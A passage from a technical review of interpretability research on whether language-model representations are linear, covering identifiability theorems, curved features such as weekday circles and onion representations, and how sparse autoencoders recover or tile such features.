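*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and lets the two models have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose a model's last layer has three dimensions, but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane. The component of the activations perpendicular to that plane then has no effect on the probabilities, so it could be zero or any nonlinear function of the text. Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same next-token distribution exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the output are related by suitable linear maps. The remaining parts can differ arbitrarily.

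They then ask which linear properties survive a change from one such model to another. One is *relational linearity*. Take a context c, such as "All roads lead to Rome", followed by a query q, such as "What is the written language?" The model represents the query linearly if there are a matrix A_q and a vector b_q such that

a(c followed by q) = A_q a(c) + b_q

for every context c. If a second model has activations a′ = Ca with C invertible, then

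a′(c followed by q) = CA_qC⁻¹ a′(c) + Cb_q,

so it has the property too. Without diversity, the same conclusion holds if the property involves only the parts of the representation that affect the output. Under these conditions, relational linearity holds in all of the models with a given next-token distribution or in none of them.

The theorem does not determine whether the answer is "all" or "none", since that depends on the distribution. Marconato and colleagues make this explicit for word pairs. When the diversity condition holds, the difference between the output vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when there is a nonzero constant β such that

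log [p(easy | c) / p(easiest | c)] = β log [p(lucky | c) / p(luckiest | c)]

for every context c. A geometric fact about the model is therefore equivalent to a regularity in the probabilities it gives to text. Without diversity, the equivalence covers only the parts of the vectors that affect the output, so the full vectors could be parallel in one model and not in another.

When researchers plot a model's vectors along their main directions of variation, they often see parallel differences between vectors. Large distortions in the parts of the vectors that don't affect the output would hide this pattern. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in practice, or that training or the architecture favours some of the equivalent models over others. They take no position on whether hidden sources exist, and they leave open why linear properties arise.

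### Replacing the second model with the world

To connect a network to the true sources, theorists put an assumed model of the world in the place of the second network. Suppose that the true label probabilities are

p(y | s) = exp(v_y · s) / Σ_y′ exp(v_y′ · s),

where each label has a fixed vector v_y. We can call such labels *log-linear*, because their log-odds are linear in the sources. If a network matches these probabilities exactly, the argument for two networks applies with s in the place of a′(x), and the network's activations are a linear function of s.

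Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, derive log-linear labels from assumptions about how the sources cluster. The sources are points on the unit sphere. Each class c has a centre v_c on the sphere, and sources in that class have density proportional to exp(κ v_c · s), which is highest at the centre. An unknown one-to-one function then maps the sources to the observations.

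The density's normalising constant depends on κ but not on the class, so if all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of κ(v_c − v_c′) · s for class c against class c′. When the class centres are varied enough, a network that minimises the cross-entropy loss must represent the sources linearly.

The labels need not be meaningful. Reizinger and colleagues first proved a version of the theorem for a task in which every training example has its own label and the network must recognise altered copies of that example. They conclude that almost any classification task is enough if the data fit their model.

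A test of the theorem used simulated data with 100 classes and 1,000 samples, and a neural network as the mixing function. A linear function of the learned activations explained 99.8% of the variance in the sources when there were five, 97.2% when there were ten and 82.1% when there were 20. With five sources and much tighter clusters (κ = 50), it explained only 65.5%. The last layers of language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the decline from five to 20 sources matters. The theorem holds for any number of sources, which suggests that limited data or imperfect training caused the decline.

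In two further simulations with clusters of a different shape, recovery was 99.6% for Gaussian clusters and 85.4% for Laplace clusters. Reizinger and colleagues count both as violations of their assumptions, but Gaussian clusters of equal spread also have linear log-odds, while Laplace clusters do not. So the Gaussian result is not evidence that recovery stays high when the log-odds aren't linear.

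They also trained networks to recognise the category of the object in images with known factors of variation, then tried to predict the other factors from the activations. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values.

| Data set and factor | From the pixels | From a simple network | From a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
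| Shapes 3D, object size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Cars 3D, elevation | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| smallNORB, elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| MPI 3D (real photographs), vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Training clearly made most of these factors easier to read out linearly, but the theorem doesn't explain why. In dSprites, every shape appears at every position, so position gives no information about the shape label, and a perfect classifier could discard it. Something else about the architecture or the training must have preserved it. These experiments also test linear readout, which is a weaker property than linear representation.

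Reizinger and colleagues ran a test on photographs that people had annotated for properties such as unusual texture or brightness. Linear classifiers detected most of these properties better than chance from the activations of ImageNet models. They also detected some, including brightness, from untrained networks or raw pixels. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that these annotations are probably not the true sources.

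### Layers with too few dimensions

Reizinger and colleagues' theorem assumes that the sources lie on a sphere and that there are as many dimensions as sources. Klindt and colleagues use it for the first step of their argument, but the second step needs sparse sources that outnumber the dimensions, a gap they acknowledge.

Zhou and Klindt's linearity theorem, described earlier, requires the last layer to have enough dimensions. If the labels are log-linear, it needs at least r, the number of independent directions in which the sources change the log-odds. The part of the activations that affects the output is then a linear function of the sources s, equal to As for some matrix A. If the number of dimensions, n, is less than r, the best network is "generically nonlinear".

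To see why, consider the best activation vector for a single input once the output vectors are fixed. At the minimum of the cross-entropy, the average output vector is the same under the network's probabilities as under the true ones:

Σ_y p_network(y | x) w_y = Σ_y p_true(y | s) w_y.

Take two sources and four labels, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the label (y₁, y₂) has the score y₁s₁ + y₂s₂. The true average of y₁ is then tanh s₁, and that of y₂ is tanh s₂. Suppose that the last layer has only one dimension and the output weight of each label is y₁ + y₂. At activation a, the network's averages of y₁ and y₂ are both tanh a, so the best activation satisfies

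2 tanh a = tanh s₁ + tanh s₂.

The sources (2, 0) and (0, 2) each give an activation of about 0.53. If the representation were linear, (2, 2) would give 1.05, but it gives 2.

The same layer can be linear with different output weights. If the weight of each label is just y₁, the best activation is s₁, and the network does not use s₂. The word "generically" excludes such special cases, where some labels respond identically to the source that the network does not use.

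The general proof assumes that a linear encoder As is the best possible. Since n is less than r, the sources can move along a line on which As stays at zero while the true probabilities change. The network's prediction is the same along this line, so the true average of the output vectors must be constant too. Each true probability is proportional to an exponential function of the position on the line, and exponentials with different rates can't cancel. The output vectors must therefore all be equal, so the network gives every label the same probability on every input. Some other linear encoder does better, which contradicts the assumption.

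Zhou and Klindt tested this threshold with 64 labels and r = 8. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one, a neural network with three hidden layers, and gave the last layer 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. They repeated the comparison for exponential, Gaussian and spherical sources, with ten random seeds each. With fewer than eight dimensions, the nonlinear encoder's probabilities were closer to the true ones in every setting. With eight or ten, both encoders matched the true probabilities almost exactly.

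The sweep supports the predicted threshold, but it measures the loss, not how curved the best representation is. The nonlinear encoder's advantage shrank as the number of dimensions approached eight. A layer that is only slightly too small may therefore be close to linear, though neither the theorem nor the experiment bounds the distortion.

The theorem doesn't cover exactly sparse sources, because its proof requires the sources to fill an open region of space and k-sparse vectors lie in a set of k-dimensional subspaces. But if those vectors still change the log-odds in r independent directions, a layer with fewer than r dimensions can't reproduce the true probabilities exactly. The proof of linearity requires an exact match, so it doesn't apply to such a layer either.

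### Recovering the individual sources

Zhou and Klindt give two ways to recover individual sources from activations that are an unknown linear map A of them. One applies when the layer has exactly as many dimensions as there are sources. It assumes that the sources follow exponential distributions whose rates depend on the label, and that neither sources nor activations can be negative. If the activations also have a fixed variance within classes and the smallest possible mean square, each unit represents a single source. This is because the entries of A must be non-negative for the activations to be non-negative, so a unit that blends two sources has a mean square above the minimum.

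In simulations with five sources, only three of ten runs reached a correlation of 0.90 with the true sources within a million training steps. All ten did with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The result depended strongly on the sources being non-negative. Flipping the sign of each source with probability 0.1 lowered the average correlation from 0.99 to 0.77, and flipping it with probability 0.5 lowered the correlation to 0.05.

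The other way allows more sources than dimensions, as sparse autoencoders do. Zhou and Klindt assume that the labels depend on the m sources only through r weighted sums, A\*s, with r less than m. If the layer has at least r dimensions, the part of the activations that affects the output is the product As, where A sends the same vectors to zero as A\* does. So if the spark of A\* is greater than 2k, this product determines every k-sparse source vector.

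In this theorem, the layer can have fewer dimensions than there are features because the labels depend on the features only through a limited number of sums, and the layer has enough dimensions for all of them. For the theorem to apply to a language model with 100,000 features and 4,000 dimensions in its last layer, all next-token log-odds would have to depend on the features through at most 4,000 fixed sums. If predicting real text takes more sums than that, the layer is too small and the result on nonlinear optima is the relevant one.

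Zhou and Klindt tested how well 16 sources could be recovered from eight dimensions, with one, two or three sources active at a time. When they supplied the linear map, sparse coding recovered the sources almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear readout explained only about half of the variance. When sparse coding also had to learn this map, called the dictionary, its estimates had a correlation of about 0.86 with the true sources for one active source, and lower for more. The encoder was linear by design, so the results concern the second step of Klindt and colleagues' argument and don't test whether training makes a representation linear.

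*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) reports how well the features of four kinds of sparse autoencoder correlate with known concepts in a real language model, Pythia-1.4b. Across eleven concepts, mostly word relations such as an adjective and its superlative, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.92. The paper's own structured autoencoder had the highest correlation for eight of them. It reached 0.79 for superlatives but only 0.49 for countries and their capitals. If the network's features matched these concepts and an autoencoder recovered them perfectly, the correlations would be near 1. The lower values could mean that the representation isn't linear in the concepts, that the autoencoders missed the right directions, or that the network's features don't correspond to these concepts.

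Zhou and Klindt also looked for indirect evidence in real networks. Units that an automated measure rated as more interpretable tended to have a closer match in another network. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four vision models and, more weakly, for three small language models. The corresponding correlations between two macaques were 0.16 and 0.14, neither statistically significant. The pattern could arise if the systems share sources, but it doesn't establish that they represent those sources linearly.

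### Where the linearity comes from

The equation L a(x) = ℓ(x) holds in every network with a softmax output, trained or untrained. When L is invertible, the last activation vector is therefore linear in the sources exactly when the network's log-odds are. Training matters only because it brings the network's probabilities close to the true ones, so a successfully trained network has log-odds that are linear in the sources exactly when the true log-odds are.

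So these proofs do not derive linearity from training alone, because they assume it of the labels instead of the representation. Suppose s₁ measures how positive a word is and s₂ is 1 if "not" comes before it. "Good" makes approving continuations more likely, but "not good" makes them less likely, so the log-odds contain a term in s₁s₂. A network that matches these log-odds perfectly must represent some linear transformation of (s₁, s₂, s₁s₂), which varies with s₁ at a different rate when "not" is present. This representation is not linear in s₁ and s₂, and by the theorem of Roeder and colleagues, the same is true of every equivalent network that meets the diversity condition.

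An analyst could treat s₁s₂ as a third feature, with its own direction d₃. This makes the representation linear again, but the dictionary is no longer unique. The third feature is active only when the first is. So if we replace d₃ with d₁ + d₃, as we did with d₂ in the last section, the new dictionary still reconstructs every vector and never uses more nonzero coefficients than the old one. Garfinkle and Hillar's conditions rule out this kind of co-occurrence.

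A defender of the argument can reply that moving the assumption is still progress, because we can measure a language model's next-token probabilities but not the true features in a hidden layer. For two features that we can name, we could write texts with neither, one or both and check whether their effects on the log-odds are additive. The test would need no dictionary, though it would be hard to extend to unnamed features.

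Log-linear labels also follow from fairly common assumptions about the sources, such as clusters of the same shape around different centres. But the labels are not log-linear when the clusters have different spreads. If a source s has mean 0 in both of two equally common classes, with standard deviation 1 in the first and 2 in the second, the log-odds of the first class are log 2 − 3s²/8. A network that matched these log-odds would represent s² and lose the sign of s.

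Another reply is that log-odds give us a reason to prefer one description over another. In the last section, replacing z₁ with z₁ exp(z₂) gave a different set of features that were zero on the same inputs. If the log-odds are linear in the original features, they aren't linear in the new ones, so an analyst who wants features whose effects on the prediction add up has a reason to reject the exponential version. This criterion defines the right features by their effect on the output. It doesn't show that they are the variables that generated the text, or that a sparse set of features with additive effects exists. Zhou and Klindt regard the existence of a true sparse generating process as the largest gap in their theory.

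### Imperfect training, ambiguous inputs and earlier layers

All the results about true sources assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Marconato and colleagues note that a language model can't match the true distribution exactly, because a softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero and some sequences of tokens never occur in real text. The log-odds can also be far off even when the loss is close to its minimum. If a token's true probability is one in a million and the network gives it one in ten million, its log-odds are off by about 2.3, but the loss rises by only about 0.0000014. Rare tokens may therefore do little to make the representation linear.

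The proofs by Reizinger and colleagues and by Zhou and Klindt also assume that the input determines the sources, but text is often ambiguous. Suppose the log-odds between two possible next tokens are −4 when a source is 0 and 4 when it is 1. If the source has a 90% chance of being 1 given the text so far, the best prediction averages the two probabilities, which gives log-odds of about 2.05. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 3.2. The last layer must produce 2.05, so it is not linear in the probability of the source either.

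The argument covers only the last layer, but researchers often train sparse autoencoders on earlier ones. An earlier layer could hold a nonlinear function of the sources that later layers make linear before the softmax. The weaker agreement between the earlier layers of the GPT-2 models is consistent with this, but those layers could also be linear in different sources.

There is some evidence of linearity in earlier layers. Marconato and colleagues cite Hernandez and colleagues (2024), who found relational linearity in the hidden layers of language models. An analyst could also train a new softmax readout on a middle layer. If it reproduced the network's final probabilities, the log-odds would be linear in that layer too, and the argument would extend to the part of the layer that the readout uses. If it didn't, the later layers would be applying a nonlinear transformation that these theorems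 don't describe.

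## Curved features in networks and what sparse autoencoders make of them

The uniqueness theorems for dictionaries assume that activation vectors are sums of fixed directions. Theory alone doesn't show whether training produces such vectors, so researchers have looked at individual features in trained networks. One clear counterexample would refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that all features are directions. Lee and colleagues point out that no counterexample can refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because it allows for exceptions.

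### Othello boards and the choice of feature

OthelloGPT, which learned to predict legal moves in Othello from the moves so far, was an early candidate for a counterexample. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, could read the board accurately from the activations, while linear probes did poorly. But linear probes succeed when they classify pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. The table shows each kind of probe's lowest and highest accuracy across eight points in the network, as reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023).

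| Probe | Labels for a square | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same range for the third kind of probe, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

The difference arises because a piece's colour is the product of two variables. Let m be 1 for the current player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour is then mt, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. If m and t are independent and each value is equally likely, mt is uncorrelated with both, so no weighted sum of m and t predicts the colour, but a nonlinear probe can compute it by multiplying them.

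Even the 75% overstates what the linear probe learned about colour. Averaged over a full game of 60 moves, about 46% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 73% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the "mine" and "yours" directions. They added these directions to the activations to change the owner of a square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it, compared with 0.12 for the earlier nonlinear editing method.

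The nonlinear probe's success was not evidence that the representation was curved, because a nonlinear probe can compute a new feature from linear ones.

### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are independent or never active together. To find candidates, they grouped sparse autoencoder directions by the angles between them and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time.

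In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups ranked by irreducibility, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have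 the circle without being able to calculate with it.

There is strong evidence that these models use a two-dimensional feature, but it is less clear that the feature is a continuous circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the arcs between the days in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. When they steered activations close to the output instead, it changed smoothly, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of continuity.

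They also looked for something the arcs could represent. In Llama, adding a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push outside the plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved inwards along one day's "spoke" instead of around the circle towards the other day.

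Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions that activations normally occupy. But if they are right about the spokes, the weekdays also have a sparse linear description. Seven directions with one active at a time would represent them well, even though all seven lie in a plane. An analyst who knew that only one was active at a time could find the lines from the data, as in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. The same seven points still form an irreducible two-dimensional feature under Engels and colleagues' definition. The two descriptions would make different predictions only if activations filled the arcs between the points.

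### Positions stored as magnitudes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a different kind of counterexample. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols.

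The researchers then edited the memory to replace a token and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. The first two methods in the table assume that each position, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, has its own linear subspace. The third assumes that a token has the same vector in every position, scaled by an amount that encodes the position.

| Assumption | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
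|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In a simplified version, each position has a tenth of the weight of the one before. With d_a and d_b as the token vectors, the sequence a, b, a becomes

d_a + 0.1d_b + 0.01d_a = 1.01d_a + 0.1d_b.

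The network outputs the token with the largest weight, subtracts it, and repeats this with the next. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes tokens one at a time, like the layers of an onion.

The memory in the simplified version is a weighted sum of token directions, and with suitable sparse data an analyst could recover those directions uniquely. But "a is in third place" has no direction of its own and is instead encoded in the second decimal digit of the coefficient 1.01. A dictionary can therefore be unique and reconstruct every vector exactly even though some features the network uses are encoded only in the values of its coefficients.

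The scaling edit also worked on the large networks, which have a linear subspace for each position, so its success alone does not prove that a network has an onion representation. Stronger evidence is that both linear edits failed on the two smallest networks, even though these networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly. Csordás and colleagues suspect that larger models could use similar codes when they need to save space, but they did not test transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

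### What would count as a refutation

To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose fixing the model, the layer, the feature and the data set. They count the feature as linearly represented if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an average error below a chosen tolerance. Whether the model uses the representation is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer. In OthelloGPT, no linear function predicts a disc's colour within a strict tolerance. A linear function does predict whether a disc is "mine" or "yours" that accurately, and interventions show that the model uses this representation.

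The proofs about log-odds concern the last layer, but Lee and colleagues note that probing and steering usually work best in the middle layers. They regard this mismatch as an open problem.

Under their definition, the day of the week is a linear feature if the seven days lie evenly around a circle. The inner product of the activation with each day's direction is always highest for the correct day, so a linear probe identifies weekdays perfectly. Yet Lee and colleagues list the weekday circle among the counterexamples. The probe would fail if the target were the angle instead of the name of the day, because the angle is not a linear function of its cosine and sine. So the result of the test also depends on how the analyst codes the feature.

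More fundamentally, the definition concerns whether features can be read out linearly, while the uniqueness theorems make the stronger assumption that activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions. A test of that assumption would check whether activation vectors are close to sparse sums of the proposed directions, including on inputs where several features occur together.

### What happens when any map is allowed

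Since some features are curved, an analyst might drop the restriction to linear maps altogether. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this would create a problem for *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

The analyst applies an invertible map to a layer's activations and assigns some of the resulting coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. The analyst then runs the network on one input, replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, and maps the result back to the layer's activations. The test succeeds if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

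Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that each layer keeps different inputs distinct, that each layer can lead to every output, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. These conditions are mild, so passing the test with an unrestricted map gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses. The theorem resembles the results on nonlinear ICA, where unrestricted functions can also fit any data.

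Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people and has to predict who receives something. The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match this algorithm to Pythia models with random, untrained weights. The match was perfect on sentences they had not used to fit the maps.

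Pythia-410M began to solve the task at around training step 3,000, but the most flexible nonlinear map gave almost perfect results at every step, even at the start. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. Its results therefore reflected what the network had learned, while the nonlinear map could do the missing computation itself.

Less flexible nonlinear maps can still fail. In another task, the maps never scored much above 50% for an algorithm that copies its first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity. They conclude that we lack a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. So if we allow curved features, we need some other restriction to replace linearity.

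### How a dictionary can rebuild a circle

A circle shows how a linear dictionary represents a curved feature. Let the activations be x = (cos θ, sin θ), where the angle θ is uniformly distributed. The dictionary has N unit vectors, evenly spaced around the circle. Their coefficients can't be negative, as in most sparse autoencoders.

Suppose first that only one direction may be active. For a point at an angle δ from the nearest direction, the best coefficient is cos δ, which leaves an error of sin δ. The largest possible δ is π/N, halfway between two directions, so the largest error is sin(π/N), or 0.38 with eight directions. Turning all the directions by the same angle leaves the distribution of errors unchanged, because the circle is symmetric under rotation, so no amount of data could single out one position of the dictionary.

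If two directions can be active at once, four directions (two perpendicular axes and their opposites) are enough to rebuild every point exactly, again at any rotation. With more than four directions, the two nearest to a point also rebuild it exactly, and their coefficients sum to (N/π) tan(π/N) on average, where N is the number of directions.

| Directions | Largest error with one active | Average sum of coefficients with two active |
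|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |

The sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum, so using more directions lowers it even after the reconstruction is perfect. But the penalty is the same at every rotation, so it can't determine the axes either. Nor can a search for independent components, because cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but dependent. When both are scaled to variance 1, the mean of the product of their squares is 0.5 at every rotation, whereas it would be 1 if they were independent. The dictionaries in the table share only the plane, which the data do determine.

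Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on this kind of circle. Autoencoders with more directions covered the circle with shorter arcs and had slightly lower loss. The loss kept falling until dozens of directions covered the circle.

But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two directions per dimension, or four for a plane. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic, since real features vary in strength, and Engels and colleagues saw such variation in the weekday circle.

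The form of the encoder probably explains the difference. A standard unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so in the plane it is active on one side of a straight line. This line can cut off a short arc of a circle of fixed radius, but if the radius varies, it cuts off a longer arc at a larger radius. A unit that responds to the same angles at every radius needs a line through the centre, so it is active over half the circle. Any even number of such units, starting from four, can reconstruct the plane exactly if their directions are evenly spaced. The average sum of coefficients at radius 1 is then always 4/π, or about 1.27, so adding directions doesn't help.

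### Whether curved features crowd out rare ones

Covering a common curved feature with many directions may leave too few for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. They assume that each direction serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature i is active on a fraction pᵢ of inputs and receives nᵢ directions, the average loss is

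p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on feature i when it is active. A simple on-or-off feature needs only one direction, so if all features were of this kind, N directions would capture the N most frequent features.

The loss on a curved feature may fall slowly as a sparse autoencoder uses more directions for it. Suppose the loss falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of directions used for that feature, and the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). The number of features found then grows in proportion to the total number of directions, N, if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an autoencoder with ten times as many directions would find only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found 3 million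 features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in practice. They measured how often the directions in two sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, were active. The frequency fell as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own formula these exponents would give a negative α, which would favour finding rare features. The measurement is weak evidence either way, because covering curved features with many directions would itself change the frequencies.

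Crowded directions should also have very close neighbours. Few directions in the Gemma autoencoders did, and in the one autoencoder that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, the nearest neighbours of those few were never active. An image model had more close neighbours, though these could be duplicates. Together with the result for varying radius, the Gemma findings make severe crowding seem unlikely in that model, but they don't rule out milder crowding.

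### Capture, tiling and dilution in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of curved features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (a *manifold* is a smooth curve or surface). In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found a circle for weekdays, a helix for years, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue running around the bowl.

They tested whether the model uses these shapes by moving activations in small steps between the averages for neighbouring values. For temperature, the next-token probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed smoothly and in the expected order. Gupta and colleagues' objection applies to the weekdays here, since smooth changes in the output don't show that the points in between represent anything. The objection is weaker for temperature, because text contains temperatures between any two that are not adjacent.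 Gupta and colleagues did not test features of this kind.

Bhalla and colleagues then distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold.

- In *capture*, a small fixed group of directions spans the manifold's subspace and rebuilds every point on it.
- In *shattering*, each direction responds to its own part of the manifold, with little overlap.
- In *dilution*, many directions respond to overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole.

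Shattering and dilution are both forms of *tiling*. All three can reconstruct the activations well, so you can't tell from a low reconstruction error which of them has occurred.

Capture has been proved under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the manifold's k-dimensional subspace, its coherence (the largest absolute cosine between two directions) must be below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error must be small. For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so no two directions in the dictionary may be closer than about 70 degrees. Eight directions evenly spaced around a circle violate this limit, since neighbours are only 45 degrees apart. The theorem also assumes an idealised method for computing the coefficients and a dictionary that already contains the right directions, so it doesn't establish whether training will find them.

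To see what training does, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained autoencoders with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders shattered the manifolds when few directions could be active and diluted them when many could.

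The capture score was highest at about four active directions per input. Capture can't have been complete at this setting, because the manifolds span between two and three dimensions on average, so four of them together need about ten active directions. The directions grouped cleanly by manifold at a higher setting, between about 8 and 16 active directions.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder for Llama on 500 million tokens and measured how much of each manifold's variance a limited number of directions could explain. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of directions was well above the manifold's dimension, which indicates dilution. Individual directions responded to parts of a manifold. For calendar years, some responded to a particular last digit and others to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that separate training runs learn different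 features partly because different sets of directions can tile the same manifold.

Recovering a whole manifold then requires finding the directions that belong to it. Engels and colleagues had grouped directions by angle, but directions that cover distant parts of a manifold may be far apart in angle. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which directions are active together. They fitted an *Ising model*, which gives each pair of directions a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if the other directions fully explain their relationship. Couplings within a group should be positive under capture, negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution.

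In a small test with only three directions per manifold, the couplings separated the manifolds for colours, weekdays and temperature more clearly than angles did. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still regard it as a workaround, because directions that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

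### Adding planes instead of lines

Much of the linear picture can survive these findings. Engels and colleagues point out that a circle is linear in one sense, since it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They propose that activation vectors are sparse sums

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + V_m f_m,

where fᵢ is now a short vector and Vᵢ places it in its own subspace. Bhalla and colleagues use a similar model, in which the original hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a ray. Features can then be curved internally but still combine by addition.

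Gupta and colleagues found some support for addition in ordinary web text. Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered in the plane, typically lying 0.65 times the circle's radius from their centre. Much of this scatter came from shifts that the preceding text caused for all seven days alike. When they subtracted these shifts, the distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. The context therefore mainly added a shift to the weekday vector and left the arrangement of the days intact.

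The intersection argument of Hillar and Sommer also applies to this model. Suppose every feature fills a plane, at most k features are active at once, and any 2k of the planes span 4k dimensions. Enough varied samples with the same active features then determine the subspace those features span, and intersecting such subspaces leaves the individual planes. In 1,000 dimensions, up to 250 features can be active at once. The planes are unique among descriptions of the same kind, but the axes within each plane are not.

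Even when a subspace is unique, the variables within it may not be, depending on the feature. Weekdays have one underlying variable, the position around the circle, so any remaining change of coordinates affects only that variable and is harmless. The colour surface has two variables, hue and lightness. If an analyst may use any smooth coordinates on the surface, a local twist can mix hue and lightness without changing their joint distribution, just as it mixed the sources in the unit square.

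Onion representations don't fit even this wider model. In their simplified version, all positions share the same token directions, so it is impossible to give each position a separate subspace.

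## What agreement between separately trained sparse autoencoders shows

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct a curved feature equally well, whereas a sparse linear description is unique under the conditions of the dictionary theorems. Nobody can check those conditions directly in a language model, but researchers can train a sparse autoencoder several times and compare the directions it learns. If there is a unique sparse linear description and training finds it, every run should return the same directions, except for their order and scale.

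*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares an autoencoder trained on a full set of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it. The paper proves that the two sets of directions converge as the data grow if four conditions hold. Both runs must use the same training objective. The average loss on each sample must approach the average loss over all activations. Training must come close to the lowest loss on its sample. All solutions with the lowest overall loss must have the same directions, up to order.

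Persistent disagreement therefore shows that at least one condition has failed, but does not show which one. The final condition also concerns whatever dictionary minimises the training loss, and that dictionary may not consist of the features the network uses.

### Why two studies report different levels of agreement

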